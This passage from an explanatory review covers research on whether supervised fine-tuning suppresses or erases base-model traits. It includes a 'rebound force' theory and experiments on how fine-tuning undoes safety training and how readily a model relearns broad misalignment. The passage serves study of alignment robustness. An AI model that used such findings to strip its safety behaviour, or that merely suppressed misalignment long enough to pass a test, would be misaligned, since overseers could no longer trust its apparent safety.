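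Their theory divides the change in a model's rate of aligned answers into a driving force, which depends on the new training data, and a rebound force, which depends on the model's current distribution. If $a$ is the current share of aligned answers, the rebound force in the simplest case is

$$F_{\text{rebound}} = -a \sum_i p_+(i)^2 + (1-a) \sum_i p_-(i)^2$$

Here $p_+(i)$ and $p_-(i)$ are the probabilities of token $i$ among the model's aligned and non-aligned answers. Each sum is 1 if the model always uses the same token and small if it spreads its probability over many tokens.

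Suppose 90% of a model's answers are aligned, and the non-aligned ones are spread evenly over ten tokens. If all the aligned answers use one token, the force is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89, a strong pull away from alignment. If the aligned answers are also spread evenly over ten tokens, the force is −0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.08. The theory predicts that alignment will be easier to undo when the aligned answers are narrow than when they are varied.

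To test this, Huang and colleagues taught safety with four datasets, ranging from refusals in a fixed template to answers in many styles. Models trained on the narrower datasets lost their safety faster, including when the second stage used only ordinary instructions not directly related to safety. That experiment is better evidence of a rebound, because training on unsafe answers would make any model less safe.

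The simplified formula contains no term for the base model. On this account, SFT weakens whatever the model currently favours, and the model could return to its pretrained behaviour without having stored it. Pretraining could still influence the result through how learning one answer affects others, which the formula leaves out.

In a third stage, Huang and colleagues took models whose scores had returned to the baseline and trained them again on the first dataset. Models that had trained on it for longer the first time relearned it faster. This held for safety, for broad misalignment and for training on positive or negative film reviews. Although the scores had recovered, the second stage had only suppressed what the first had taught, not erased it. A developer who retrains a misaligned model until it passes a test may therefore leave it unusually easy to misalign again.

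### Where supervised fine-tuning acts in the network

If the base model's traits survive fine-tuning, there should be traces of them inside the tuned model. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) compared base and SFT versions of Mistral 7B and of OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They chose these families because both have versions trained with SFT but not with RLHF or DPO.

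CKA compares which inputs produce similar internal activity in two models, and equals 1 when the pattern is the same in both. In the largest OLMo 2 model, it stayed above 0.98 for the first 56 layers, then fell to about 0.94 in the last one. The average activity also shifted much more in the final five layers than in most of the others. In the researchers' own fine-tuning of a 13-billion-parameter model, the attention weights changed about twice as much in the last layer as in the early ones.

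The model's prediction of the next word also forms in the final layers. Predictions read from the first 50 layers of the largest model were less than 5% accurate, while those from near the end exceeded 60% on MMLU. A change in style would naturally be concentrated there, as it was when Chen and colleagues reproduced much of a chat model's behaviour by retraining only the final layer. The stable middle layers are consistent with base-model knowledge surviving SFT, but a model with similar activity in those layers can still give different answers.

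Zhao and colleagues also exchanged blocks of layers between the base and SFT models. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the swaps changed MMLU accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points, too little to show which layers matter. They got clearer results by training added weights in a single block. In the 7-billion-parameter model, training a fifth of the layers, near the middle, raised GSM8K accuracy to 37.5%, compared with 28% from training every layer. In the smallest model, training only the last fifth gave 13.5%, compared with 19% from training every layer. The layers that SFT changes most are therefore not necessarily the ones where training helps most.

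### Suppressed or lost

The evidence suggests most strongly that SFT suppresses the base model's traits rather than removing them. An unusual prompt brought back some variety in one tuned model, and restoring pretrained layers did the same in another. Models whose refusals had weakened still distinguished harmful from harmless requests internally. Some traits also persist without any intervention. For example, models still give more weight to a professor's claim, although most of the released models in that comparison had further training besides SFT.

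It is harder to show that a trait has been lost. Mistral-Instruct makes a mistake about Facebook's name, but SFT may have erased the fact or only made the model less likely to state it. SFT and DPO may also have erased the base model's pattern of which questions it gives way on under pressure from users, since almost none of that pattern remains in the answers afterwards. Showing that the pattern is lost would require seriously trying to restore it and failing, for instance with a little training on ordinary web text.

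The matching test for RL is missing. Huang and colleagues leave RLHF and DPO to future work, and Zhao and colleagues excluded models trained with either. A fair test would train one copy of a base model with SFT and another with RL until both were equally safe, give them identical further training, and count the steps until each returned to its original behaviour. The result is hard to predict. RL reinforces answers that the model already gives, which might leave more of the base model intact. But RL can also concentrate a model's probability on very few answers, and if the rebound theory extends to RL, such a model would return to its old behaviour faster.
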